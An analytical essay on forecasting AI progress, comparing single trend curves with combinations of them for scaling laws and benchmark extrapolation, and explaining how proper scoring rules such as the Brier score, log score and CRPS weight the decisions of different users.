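Adding more curves does little if their errors have a common cause. Suppose each of K curves has an error variance of 1 and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

At a correlation of 0.9, averaging eight curves lowers the variance only to 0.91, and no number of curves can bring it below 0.9.

*Combining Forecasts* (2020) reports that forecast errors are almost always positively correlated, often highly so. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the forecasts usually relying on overlapping information and similar methods. AI trends are an extreme case, because forecasters fit them to the same few dozen AI models and all of the curves extrapolate from the past.

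A new training method can therefore make all the trend models wrong at once. For example, Epoch AI dated a speed-up in AI progress to April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Most curves fitted to the slower period before it would have been too low. A steeply accelerating curve might have come close, but the earlier data gave little reason to choose one.

A supply shock could push the errors the other way. If an export ban or a factory shutdown halved the supply of AI chips for a year, trends over calendar time would probably all be too high, because they implicitly depend on compute growing as before. A scaling law might still correctly predict the loss from a given amount of compute, but the forecaster would now need a separate forecast of how much compute developers could get. Combining models with different inputs is therefore likely to help more than adding another curve fitted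 to the same dates.

Shared errors also make a mixture look more certain than it should, because curves that leave out the same shock can agree closely and so add little between-model variance. A forecaster can add variance for such shocks, but has very few past trend breaks to use in judging how much to add.

### Forecasts that missed in one direction

Reviews of recent AI forecasts show how common shared errors can be among people. But they score people's judgements, which may draw on trends, news and intuition, so they can't show how correlated the errors of particular curves are.

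Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In August 2025, Todd forecast faster progress than most, but still expected AI to score only 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

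There were exceptions. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is an equal-weight average of the two. If progress on Epoch's index had been 8 points a year on the old trend and 15 on the new one, and the new trend had continued, the average would be 7 points too low after two years and the old trend alone would be 14 points too low. Averaging halved the error. Picking the faster trend would have done better, but nobody could have been sure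 of that at the time.

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their errors were more mixed:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer-use tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
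| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were far too low on revenue and Cybench, almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. This group was mostly early-career and expected fast progress, so it doesn't represent forecasters in general. That may be partly why its errors look less one-sided than those of the forecasts in Todd's review.

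The revenue question shows why a large crowd may not help. Many respondents seem to have started from the survey's outdated figure of $4.7 billion and assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Taking the median of hundreds of forecasts couldn't correct a baseline and a growth rate that so many of them shared. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals for revenue contained the outcome, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

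If a combination keeps missing in the same direction, a forecaster can correct it directly. Liu and Vasnev add half of the latest error to the next forecast. In the 1953 airline data, this cut the average's mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger gain than the original averaging brought. They found that adding about half the error was also a good starting point for US economic forecasts.

For compute planning, the delay makes this much less useful. The most recent two-year forecast whose error is known was made two years ago, perhaps before the change that matters now. Forecasters can also overcorrect together. In the survey, the median FrontierMath forecast made before OpenAI announced its o3 model was about 30% below the eventual score, while the median after the announcement was about 10% above it. A correction that helps on one measure may also not help on another. Raising every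 benchmark forecast for 2025 would have reduced the error on Cybench but increased it on SWE-bench Verified.

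## Whether combining curves has beaten the best curve

Frontier AI has only one history, so there are few chances to test whether a mixture of curves forecasts it better than the best single curve. Training runs offer many more, because a researcher can take hundreds of finished runs, hide the later part of each curve, extrapolate from the rest and check the forecasts the same day.

### Adding curves together

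Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, extrapolated accuracy curves so that people tuning neural networks could stop poor runs early. Their method adds up 11 formulas, each a plausible shape for such a curve:

y(t) = w₁·f₁(t; θ₁) + … + w₁₁·f₁₁(t; θ₁₁) + noise

Here y(t) is the network's accuracy after t rounds of training, θ_k are the parameters of formula k, and w_k is its weight. Domhan and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) rather than looking for one best fit. MCMC is a random walk through the possible weights and parameters that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step of the walk gives one complete curve, and the values of these curves at a later round form the predictive distribution for that round. The fraction of curves above a given accuracy estimates the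 chance that the run will reach it.

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one formula is right, whereas a weighted sum assumes that the truth is a blend. In the compute example, with equal weights on the steady and accelerating trends, Bayesian model averaging gives a 50% chance of demand near 8 times today's and a 50% chance of demand near 20 times, while a weighted sum predicts 14 times. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2014) had tried Bayesian model averaging in an earlier version of their work, but it often settled too confidently on a single imperfect curve. Yao and colleagues later showed the same failure in simulations.

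Wistuba and Pedapati (2020), in *Learning to Rank Learning Curves*, found that the weighted sum underestimated a run's performance when it had only a short stretch of the curve. MCMC is also slow, because it has to be rerun for every new curve. In 2023, Adriaensen, Hutter and colleagues replaced it with LC-PFN, a neural network trained in advance on synthetic curves, many of them weighted sums of different formulas. LC-PFN extrapolates a new curve in a single pass.

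### A network trained on invented curves

In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a network of this kind for scaling laws. They wrote a program that picks a family of curves at random, draws its parameters, adds noise and splits the result into an earlier and a later part. They trained the network on 1.6 million such curves to predict the later part from the earlier part, using the log score.

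This training makes the network approximate Bayesian model averaging. A forecaster gets the best expected log score by reporting the true probabilities, given what is known. When curves are drawn from several families, those probabilities are an average of the families' predictions, weighted by each family's posterior probability. The network learns these weights indirectly, from how often each family produced a similar beginning in training, without calculating a marginal likelihood.

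Lee and colleagues used two basic families. One is a power law that levels off, y = a·(1/x + d)^b. The other is a delayed power law,

y − c = a·x^(−b)·(y₀ − y)^α,

which stays near its starting level y₀ for a while before falling towards a floor c. Their full version also joins up to four pieces at random breaks and lets some curves rise for a time. The rises are there for double descent, a pattern in which error falls, rises and then falls again as a model or its training data grows.

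They tested the network on 324 real curves: 72 from image classification, 44 from language tasks, 192 from ColPret (a collection of language-model training records) and 16 with double descent. For comparison, they fitted five formulas directly, the most flexible being the broken neural scaling law, which smoothly joins several power laws. Their main measure was the root mean square error in the logarithm of the outcome, so 0.03 means a typical miss of about 3%.

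| Curves | Best formula, fitted directly | Network: levelling power law only | Network: delayed power law only | Network: both families | Network: both, with breaks and rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.041 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Language | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| ColPret | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Double descent | 0.047 | 0.131 | 0.058 | 0.071 | 0.033 |

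The full network beat the best directly fitted formula in all four groups, even when that formula was chosen in hindsight for each group. This is the strongest result in favour of combining curves, though the gains are less even than the averages suggest. About four-fifths of the gain on images comes from one dataset, Caltech101. The network's advantage over the broken scaling law is 31% across all four image datasets, but 14% without Caltech101.

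A single formula also beat the network on some of the simpler language curves. On machine translation, the delayed power law fitted by MCMC had an error of 0.014, against 0.025 for the network. On language modelling, the same formula fitted directly had an error of 0.0009, against 0.0013. Lee and colleagues suggest that these curves are so simple that allowing for double descent only makes the network's predictions worse. On BIG-Bench, a set of varied language tasks, they report an error of 0.020 for the network, but working back from their overall language average gives about 0.010. The higher number is probably a copying mistake, since it matches the entry for a dataset of bird images to the last digit. The levelling power law had an error of 0.009, lower than both figures for the network.

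Covering many combinations of curves does not by itself explain the network's success. LC-PFN also covers many, yet it lost to the best single formula on images, language and double descent, and won only on ColPret. However, Adriaensen and colleagues had designed it to predict accuracy over training time, and Lee and colleagues had to flip and rescale the scaling curves before it could use them.

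### Two families against one

The three middle columns of the table come closest to a direct test of averaging, because their networks differ only in which families produced the training curves. Networks trained on both families did better than those trained on either alone for image, language and ColPret curves. On double descent curves, the network trained on the delayed power law alone did better.

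However, the single-family networks are a weak baseline. On images, the network trained only on delayed power laws had an error of 0.050, while fitting the same formula directly gave 0.042. The two-family network improves on the best directly fitted formula by only about 6% on images, about a third on language and about a fifth on ColPret. It does worse than that formula on double descent.

Its log scores are less favourable too. Higher is better here, and the figures are averages per predicted point:

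| Curves | Delayed power law only | Both families |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Language | 2.83 | 2.92 |
| ColPret | 2.24 | 2.23 |
| Double descent | 2.01 | 1.20 |

Adding a second family usually brought the central forecast closer to the outcome without giving the outcome a higher probability. On double descent, the combined forecast scored 0.81 below the better family alone. An exact mixture could fall that far behind only if the better family's weight were typically below 0.45. Either the early data pointed to the wrong family, or the network approximated the mixture badly.

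Adding possible curve shapes improved some results and worsened others. Allowing breaks raised the log score on ColPret from 2.23 to 2.74. Allowing rises as well cut the error on double descent from 0.051 to 0.033 but increased it on language from 0.015 to 0.019. Fitting the language curves seldom required rises, but the network still had to give rises some probability.

When a synthetic curve consisted only of falling pieces, Lee and colleagues always cut it within the last piece, so the training data included no such curve that broke after the cut. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unexpected break, and that allowing for one would make every forecast too vague. In one of their double-descent examples, the observed part only falls, and the network fails to predict the rise that follows. The choice of where to cut these curves matters a great deal for applying the method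 to AI progress, because frontier forecasters worry most about breaks of this kind, such as the arrival of reasoning models.

The network's uncertainty estimates were also useful for choosing which observation to add next. Lee and colleagues started from four observations and repeatedly added the point where the network was least confident. The network's predictions of the remaining points generally improved faster than those of the MCMC fits. Mohammadi's method similarly runs the next simulation where models disagree.

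### Averaging two forecasts made with hints

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler kind of combination for benchmarks that small models cannot do. If every small model scores near zero, a curve through their scores is almost no help in predicting when a larger one will succeed. To get around this, the paper gives the models part of a worked solution. In "truncation" a model receives the beginning of the solution, and in "masking" it receives the whole solution with random words hidden. The hint level H runs from 0, for no help, to 1.

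Accuracy rises smoothly with both the hint level and the scale of the model, C, which is the logarithm of its training compute or its number of parameters. van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fit one S-curve to both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁·C + β₂·H + β₃))

F is a floor, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. The method fits the formula to small models at 11 hint levels, then sets H to zero to forecast a larger model's accuracy without hints. It does this separately for truncation and masking and averages the two forecasts with equal weights.

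They tested the average in 19 cases, which differed in the family of models, the benchmark and the number of small models in the fit. In 17 of them, the average predicted the largest model's accuracy better than an ordinary S-curve fitted to scores without hints. Some of the differences were very large. The ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition. That model scored 12%, and the average was off by 3 percentage points.

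These results are much stronger evidence about hints than about averaging, because the ordinary curve was fitted without the hinted scores. A test of averaging would compare the average with each of its two components. Van Adrichem and colleagues plot the component forecasts but count wins only against the ordinary curve. They do report that averaging worked well on Delphi, a series of language models trained at increasing scales. When they extrapolated beyond ten times the compute, forecasts were much too low with masking alone and much too high with truncation alone.

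The average of two forecasts can be more accurate than both only if one is too low and the other too high. If one is a points too low and the other b points too high, the average misses by half the difference between a and b. This is smaller than both errors only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

Better information improved forecasts at least as visibly as averaging did. For Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues also tried a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has the solution influences each word the weaker model writes. A single forecast based on these hints, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the target's compute, came within 3 points of the target's 25.9% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ordinary curve was 13 points too low. Repeating the training runs also reduced this method's mean error, from 10.2 points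 with one run at each scale to 3.3 points with several runs at most of the scales.

They also prove when a hint can't help. Suppose a hint gives the model the correct answer with probability H. A model that scores a without help will then score H + (1 − H)·a, which anyone could calculate from a and H. The new scores contain no new information, so no way of fitting them can improve the forecast. The same reasoning applies to fitting more curves to the same few scores.

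### One better formula

An alternative to averaging imperfect formulas is to find a better one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, start from the two-resource Chinchilla law, whose separate terms for model size N and training data D imply that the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much data it gets. They found that it does, and added one parameter, k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

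With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. Any other value makes the effects of size and data depend on each other. Yao and colleagues prefer this kind of more general model to a mixture.

Videau and colleagues compared the laws on two sets of training runs, 404 from an earlier study called Farseer and 134 of their own, plus a few larger runs for the hardest test. The table gives the average percentage error in loss on runs outside the range of the fit:

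| Held-out runs | Farseer: Chinchilla law | Farseer: Skaling | Own runs: Chinchilla law | Own runs: Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Both, far beyond the fit | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The largest improvement, from 5.17% to 0.70%, is based on only three runs, and the corresponding improvement on Farseer is negligible. The other gains are consistent. Extra parameters alone don't explain them, since a rival law with nine parameters did worse than Skaling in every row, though Videau and colleagues acknowledge that that law may have been harder to fit.

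Forecasters could have chosen Skaling for these data without hindsight, using an ordinary validation test. Its error on held-out runs within the fitted range was about half the Chinchilla law's or less. With hundreds of runs and a gap that wide, weighting the laws by posterior support would presumably also put nearly all the weight on Skaling, so a mixture would give almost the same forecast as Skaling alone. The two laws were about equally accurate on the original Chinchilla runs and on a set of runs on computer code, where k was between 0.77 and 0.90.

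The better formula also changes how to divide compute between data and model size, a decision that had seemed fairly safe. On the Farseer runs, the two laws' recommended ratios of data to parameters differ about tenfold at ten times the largest compute in the data. It is also unsettled whether the ratio should rise or fall with compute, since Skaling's recommended ratio falls on the Farseer runs but rises on Videau and colleagues' own runs.

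*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more elaborate formula. It covers model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate together. It also allows for breaks in the trend and for the rise in error when a model trains too long on the same data. It gave the best extrapolation on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. For ImageNet, with three inputs varying together, its error was 0.017, compared with 0.254 for an extension of the Chinchilla law that allows for repeated data.

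That law is easy to beat because it can't represent many of the patterns in the data. A more informative comparison is with three simplified versions of the new formula. All three can match any smooth curve if they have enough parameters, but they assume less about how the inputs interact. The best of them had an error of 0.022 on ImageNet, and one of the three did best on each of the remaining 10 tasks. Caballero and colleagues therefore have a good case that the right assumptions improve extrapolation, although the margin is modest. They also found that the formula can extrapolate accurately past a break only if it has data sufficiently close to the break.

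Neither study compares its formula with an average of curves. Each shows that a good curve beats worse ones, but not whether a mixture that included the good curve would have done better still.

### Learning the shapes from real runs

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, use a neural network called NeuNeu instead of a formula. They trained it on 144 real training runs, covering six sizes of language model and 24 datasets. Each run had scores on 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 accuracy curves. For a new run, NeuNeu predicts later accuracies from those in the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the language model gives to individual pieces of a text.

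NeuNeu's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic law, an S-curve that converts a language model's loss into accuracy. The logistic law had the advantage of knowing the true future loss, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. When Hu and colleagues withheld the text probabilities from NeuNeu, about 90% of the improvement remained, so most of it came from learning how accuracy curves usually continue. NeuNeu's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the outcomes. It also beat the logistic law on tasks outside its training data.

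The same experiment also tested combined curves, because LC-PFN was one of the baselines. LC-PFN beat the logistic law on seven of the ten benchmarks that Hu and colleagues list, even though only the logistic law was given the future loss. But one of the other three was MMLU, an exam that supplies 57 of the 66 tasks. If every task counts equally, LC-PFN's mean error works out at about 3.7 points, slightly worse than the logistic law's. Averaging over invented curves was therefore roughly as accurate as using one standard formula with the future loss, and learning from real curves was much more accurate than either.

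NeuNeu is evidence against choosing a few formulas and weighting them, but not against spreading a forecast across several curve shapes. When the start of a run fits several continuations, the network's predictive distribution should cover them in proportion to how often each followed similar starts. It learns those proportions from thousands of examples. Frontier AI has only one history, so nobody could train a comparable network on it.

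Hu and colleagues also tested whether better predictions help in choosing between configurations. For pairs of runs with different configurations, each method used the first 20% of training to predict which run would end with the higher score on a task. NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic law 63.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Compared with the logistic law, NeuNeu had 44% lower average error and made about 36% fewer wrong choices.

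More accurate predictions don't always produce better rankings. When Wistuba and Pedapati ranked 50 partly trained image networks, the method with by far the smallest squared error gave erratic rankings, because tiny changes in its predictions reordered the networks. Ranking the networks by their latest score worked better than some of the more elaborate methods.

### A small test on frontier records

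All these experiments concern training runs, where researchers have many curves and can control the conditions. Epoch AI's backtest did use frontier trends, but it scored its eight curves one at a time. The three curves fitted earlier to the 16 record scores on Epoch's index allow a rough comparison with a mixture. These are their errors in index points on the three later dates, along with those of a simple average of the three forecasts:

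| Forecast | June 2026 | 1 September | November | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lines | −1 | +2 | −7 | 4.2 |
| Quadratic | +3 | +9 | +1 | 5.5 |
| One straight line | −2 | +1 | −8 | 4.8 |
| Equal-weight average | 0 | +4 | −5 | 3.5 |

The equal-weight average had a lower error than the curve that proved best in hindsight. Weighting by posterior support put nearly all the weight on the separate lines, so that mixture had the same error as they did, 4.2. The equal-weight average did better because it gave a third of the weight to the quadratic, which was too high in the summer but nearly right in November. Treating the two straight-line trends as near-duplicates and giving the quadratic half the weight produces an error of 3.6, almost the same as the equal-weight average. The median of the three forecasts would not have helped, since it was the separate lines' forecast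 on all three dates.

Three dates are very little evidence, especially since the record didn't change between June and September. The result depends on a single release. If November's record had been below about 170.5 instead of 174, the separate lines would have beaten the average.

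## What scoring rules reward, and whose decisions they stand for

On Epoch's index, the equal-weight average of three curves had the lowest root mean square error, but a different forecast would have come first under another measure. Suppose a company builds capacity to match a forecast of the index, and a shortfall costs it nine times as much as a surplus of the same size. Each forecast's loss is then 0.9 for every point it was too low and 0.1 for every point it was too high. The quadratic was never too low, so its average loss over the same three dates is only 0.4, compared with about 1.6 for the equal-weight average, 2.5 for the separate lines and 3.0 for the single straight line.

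A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Choosing a rule means deciding which errors matter, which depends on who will use the forecast.

### Five scores and the best report under each

| Score | Formula | Report with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (x − y)² | The mean |
| Quantile loss | α·(y − x) if y > x, and (1 − α)·(x − y) otherwise | The α-quantile, which the outcome stays below with probability α |
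| Brier score | (p − y)² | The probability of the event |
| Log score | −ln p(y) | The probability of every outcome |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz | The probability of every outcome |

Here x is a single-number forecast and y is the outcome. For the Brier score, p is the forecast probability of an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the log score, p(y) is the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to the outcome. In the CRPS, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for all five scores, so the log score has the opposite sign from the one used earlier.

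The company's charge is the quantile loss with α = 0.9. Raising x slightly adds 0.1 per unit to the charge if the outcome is below x and subtracts 0.9 per unit if it is above. The expected increase and decrease are equal when the chance of an outcome below x is 90%, so the company should build to the 90% quantile. With α = ½, the quantile loss is half the absolute error, and the best report is the median.

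A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game, in 1950. The proof that he found one is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected Brier score is

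q·(1 − p)² + (1 − q)·p² = (p − q)² + q·(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q.

Similar-looking formulas can fail this test. If the score were |p − y|, the expected score would be q + p·(1 − 2q). Someone who believed the probability was 30% would then do best by reporting 0%.

The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. It can also separate forecasts that share a median. In the first compute example, the steady trend and the mixture (a quarter, a half and a quarter on 3, 8 and 20 times today's demand) both had a median of 8. Their CRPS values differ:

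| Demand in two years | Steady trend | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times today's | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 8 times today's | 0 | 1.1 |
| 20 times today's | 12.0 | 7.1 |

If the mixture's weights are right, it averages 3.2 and the steady trend 4.25.

With enough data, the true distribution gets the best average under every proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes one exception, taken from earlier work. If both forecasters make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other does and more, the better-informed forecaster wins under any proper score. Curves fitted to AI trends don't meet that condition, since most are fitted to the same short record and none makes ideal use of it. The choice of score can therefore decide which curve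 wins. Large forecasting sites make different choices, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the log score.

### A score as an average over users

For yes-or-no events, we can work out exactly what a choice of score implies. Suppose a user can pay C to avert a loss of L if the event happens. Paying is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds C/L, the user's decision threshold θ. If we measure money so that L = 1, paying costs θ. The user's regret is the extra cost they bear compared with someone who knows the future. If they pay and the event doesn't happen, their regret is θ. If they don't pay and it does happen, they lose 1 when they could have paid θ, so their regret is 1 − θ. Otherwise, their regret is zero.

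Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of these regrets over users with different thresholds, subject to technical conditions that don't matter in practice. Conversely, any set of non-negative weights produces a proper score. Ehm and colleagues trace the first result to work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and Schervish in 1989.

The Brier score shows how this works. Give every threshold between 0 and 1 the same weight, 2. If a forecast says p and the event doesn't happen, every user with a threshold below p has acted needlessly. Their regrets add up to

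∫₀ᵖ 2θ dθ = p².

If the event does happen, every user with a threshold of p or more has failed to act, and the total is

∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − θ) dθ = (1 − p)².

These are the two possible Brier scores. Replacing the constant weight with 1/(θ(1 − θ)) gives −ln(1 − p) and −ln p, the two possible log scores. That weight is about 101 at a threshold of 1% and 4 at 50%, so the log score depends much more than the Brier score on users who act on very small probabilities or only when nearly certain.

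A forecast with a better Brier score is therefore also more valuable to a particular population of users. People who rank forecasts by accuracy and people who rank them by decision value disagree about how much weight to give different users' decisions.

Equal weights are not fully neutral, because they favor users with more money at stake. The formulas set every user's possible loss at 1, so a user with ten times as much at stake counts as ten users. Suppose instead that all users pay the same amount to act but differ in how much they could lose. For each dollar of regret, the Brier score then gives a user with a 20% threshold four times the weight of a user with a 5% threshold, while the log score weights them almost equally, at 1.25 to 1.05. Someone who compares users by what they pay to act might find the log score more even-handed, at least at low thresholds.

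### Ten periods and one event

Suppose an event, such as a shortage of compute, happens in one of ten periods. Forecaster A gives it a 4% chance in every period, and forecaster B gives it 30%. Two users can each avert a loss of 10. One would pay 0.5 per period to do so, which makes its threshold for acting 5%. The other would pay 2, which makes its threshold 20%. The table also includes a forecaster who always says 10%, which is how often the event happens.

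| Forecast | Average Brier score | Total cost to the user who pays 0.5 | Total cost to the user who pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 4% | 0.094 | 10 | 10 |
| B: always 30% | 0.130 | 5 | 20 |
| Always 10% | 0.090 | 5 | 10 |

A has the better Brier score, and the log score gives the same ranking, averaging 0.36 for A and 0.44 for B. But with A's forecasts neither user ever acts, and both suffer the full loss of 10. With B's forecasts both act every time, which reduces the first user's loss by 5 and increases the second's by 10. The first user should therefore prefer B, even though its forecasts are less accurate.

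The two users agree about the third forecaster, who does at least as well as A and B for both of them. Conflicts between accuracy and usefulness of this kind arise when the available forecasts are flawed in different ways. (Of course, nobody knew in advance that the event would happen in exactly one period of ten.)

### Murphy diagrams

Two users can't represent everyone, so Ehm and colleagues propose plotting the result for every threshold. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after A. H. Murphy, who drew similar ones for weather forecasts in the 1970s. The height of the curve at a threshold θ is the average penalty over the record of forecasts and outcomes. The penalty is θ when the forecast was above the threshold and the event didn't happen, and 1 − θ when the forecast was at or below the threshold and the event did happen. The penalty is otherwise zero. Each set of rival forecasts has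 its own curve on the same axes, covering all thresholds from 0 to 1.

In the ten-period example, a user who always acts has an average regret of 0.9·θ, and one who never acts has 0.1·(1 − θ). The curves for A and B are therefore easy to work out:

| Threshold | Using A | Using B | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | Acts | Acts | Same |
| 4% to 10% | Doesn't act | Acts | B |
| 10% to 30% | Doesn't act | Acts | A |
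| Above 30% | Doesn't act | Doesn't act | Same |

The average Brier score is twice the area under the curve. (Some versions double the heights, so that the area equals the Brier score.) B's advantage between 4% and 10% amounts to 0.0036 in Brier score, and A's advantage between 10% and 30% amounts to 0.0400, so A leads by 0.0364. A wins mainly because its range of thresholds is wider and extends further from the point where the curves cross. The Brier score counts that range the same whether or not any real users have thresholds there.

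If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast is at least as good for every user and under every proper score. The gap between the two curves is piecewise linear and can jump only at probabilities that one of the forecasters gave, so checking this on real data only requires comparing the curves at those values and just below them.

When the curves cross, the best forecast depends on the user, and there are always two proper scores that rank the forecasts differently. Crossing is common. Ehm and colleagues compared ten forecasters on 21 yes-or-no questions, using artificial data that imitated a public forecasting survey. Only 3 of the 45 pairs had one forecaster who was at least as good as the other for every user. One forecaster was best over a wide range of thresholds, but four others were each the sole best at some thresholds.

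Sometimes one forecaster does better than another at every threshold. Over 186 quarters, professional economists did so against a statistical model based on interest rates when forecasting whether the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter. But the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds, and the model did relatively better when forecasting further ahead.

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) describes a case where meteorologists caused the crossing. Meteorologists at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology edit automated thunderstorm forecasts before publishing them. Over the seas north of Australia, the official forecasts were worse than the automated ones for users with thresholds between 22% and 29%, and at least as good for everyone else. The meteorologists had often capped the probability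 just below 30% to match a separate outlook that called thunderstorms "possible". The Brier score for the day-ahead forecasts favoured the official version, while a score that counted only the outlook's two thresholds, 9.5% and 29.5%, slightly favoured the automated one. The reason for this disagreement would have been hard to find without the diagram.

Murphy diagrams need a lot of data. For two constant forecasts such as A and B, the curves cross at the event's observed frequency, here 10%. If the event had happened twice, they would have crossed at 20%, and the user who pays 2 would have had no reason to prefer A. If the true chance is 10% per period and the periods are independent, there is a 35% chance of no event in ten periods, in which case A would look at least as good as B for every user. Few AI forecasts have long enough records for a diagram to show much more than luck.

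### Which thresholds should count

Anyone who reports a single score has to choose how much weight to give each decision threshold. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) criticises the Brier score for counting a threshold of 90% as much as one of 5%, even when the decision-maker uses only one of them. Medical researchers made a similar objection in 2017. A doctor might reasonably order a biopsy at a 5% or 20% chance of cancer, but no doctor would wait for an 80% chance.

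Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, accept the objection but not the conclusion that proper scores are unsuitable. They propose averaging regret over plausible thresholds only. This is a sensible compromise when users roughly know their costs, but the limits of the range can still determine the winner. With equal weights in the ten-period example, a range of 5% to 20% favours A, 5% to 12% favours B, and 5% to 15% gives an exact tie.

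A forecaster may also serve several groups whose decision thresholds are uncertain. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, shows that averaging the groups' thresholds into one set of weights can give the worst-served group a poor guarantee. The weights with the best guarantee depend on the group that cares most about each threshold, and they never fall below a minimum. In two synthetic experiments, these weights improved the guarantee, but models trained with them did not always perform better.

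Many machine learning researchers avoid the question by using accuracy, the share of cases in which the forecast was on the right side of 50%. This amounts to counting only users with a threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, and the Brier and log scores were rare. In the ten-period example, A and B are both 90% accurate, although A leads each user to the opposite decision from B.

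The log score's heavy weights at the extremes are controversial too. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, the score is infinite, which makes the forecaster's average infinite from then on. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, found such a case among solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite log score. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin".

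The log score's severe penalty is easier to justify for AI trends. Someone who treats the ceiling of a fitted S-curve as certain gives no probability to anything above it, and a single release can prove that wrong. A user who didn't prepare because the forecast ruled the event out might lose a great deal. Another advantage of the log score is that a mixture can't fall far behind its best member. But one mistaken zero can determine the result, which makes the log score a poor way to compare forecasts on everything else, so it makes sense to report the Brier score as well.

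The weights also affect the choice between ways of combining forecasts. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares several and notes that the log and Brier scores can rank them differently. A finding that mixtures beat single curves, or that equal weights beat fitted ones, may therefore not hold under a score other than the one the researchers used.

### Forecasts of a quantity

Squared error, the usual score for trend curves, is also an average over users. Ehm and colleagues describe an investor who can pay a fixed price θ for an asset that will turn out to be worth y, and who buys if the forecast x is above θ. The investor makes a mistake only if the price lies between the forecast and the outcome, and the mistake costs |y − θ|. Adding up twice this cost over all prices gives (x − y)².

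This explains why, in the first compute example, moving the forecast from 8 to 9.75 lowered the expected squared error but was worth nothing to the company deciding whether to expand. The company's break-even point is 2, so it would make the same decision with either forecast. The whole improvement comes from users whose break-even point is between 8 and 9.75, because only they would change their decision.

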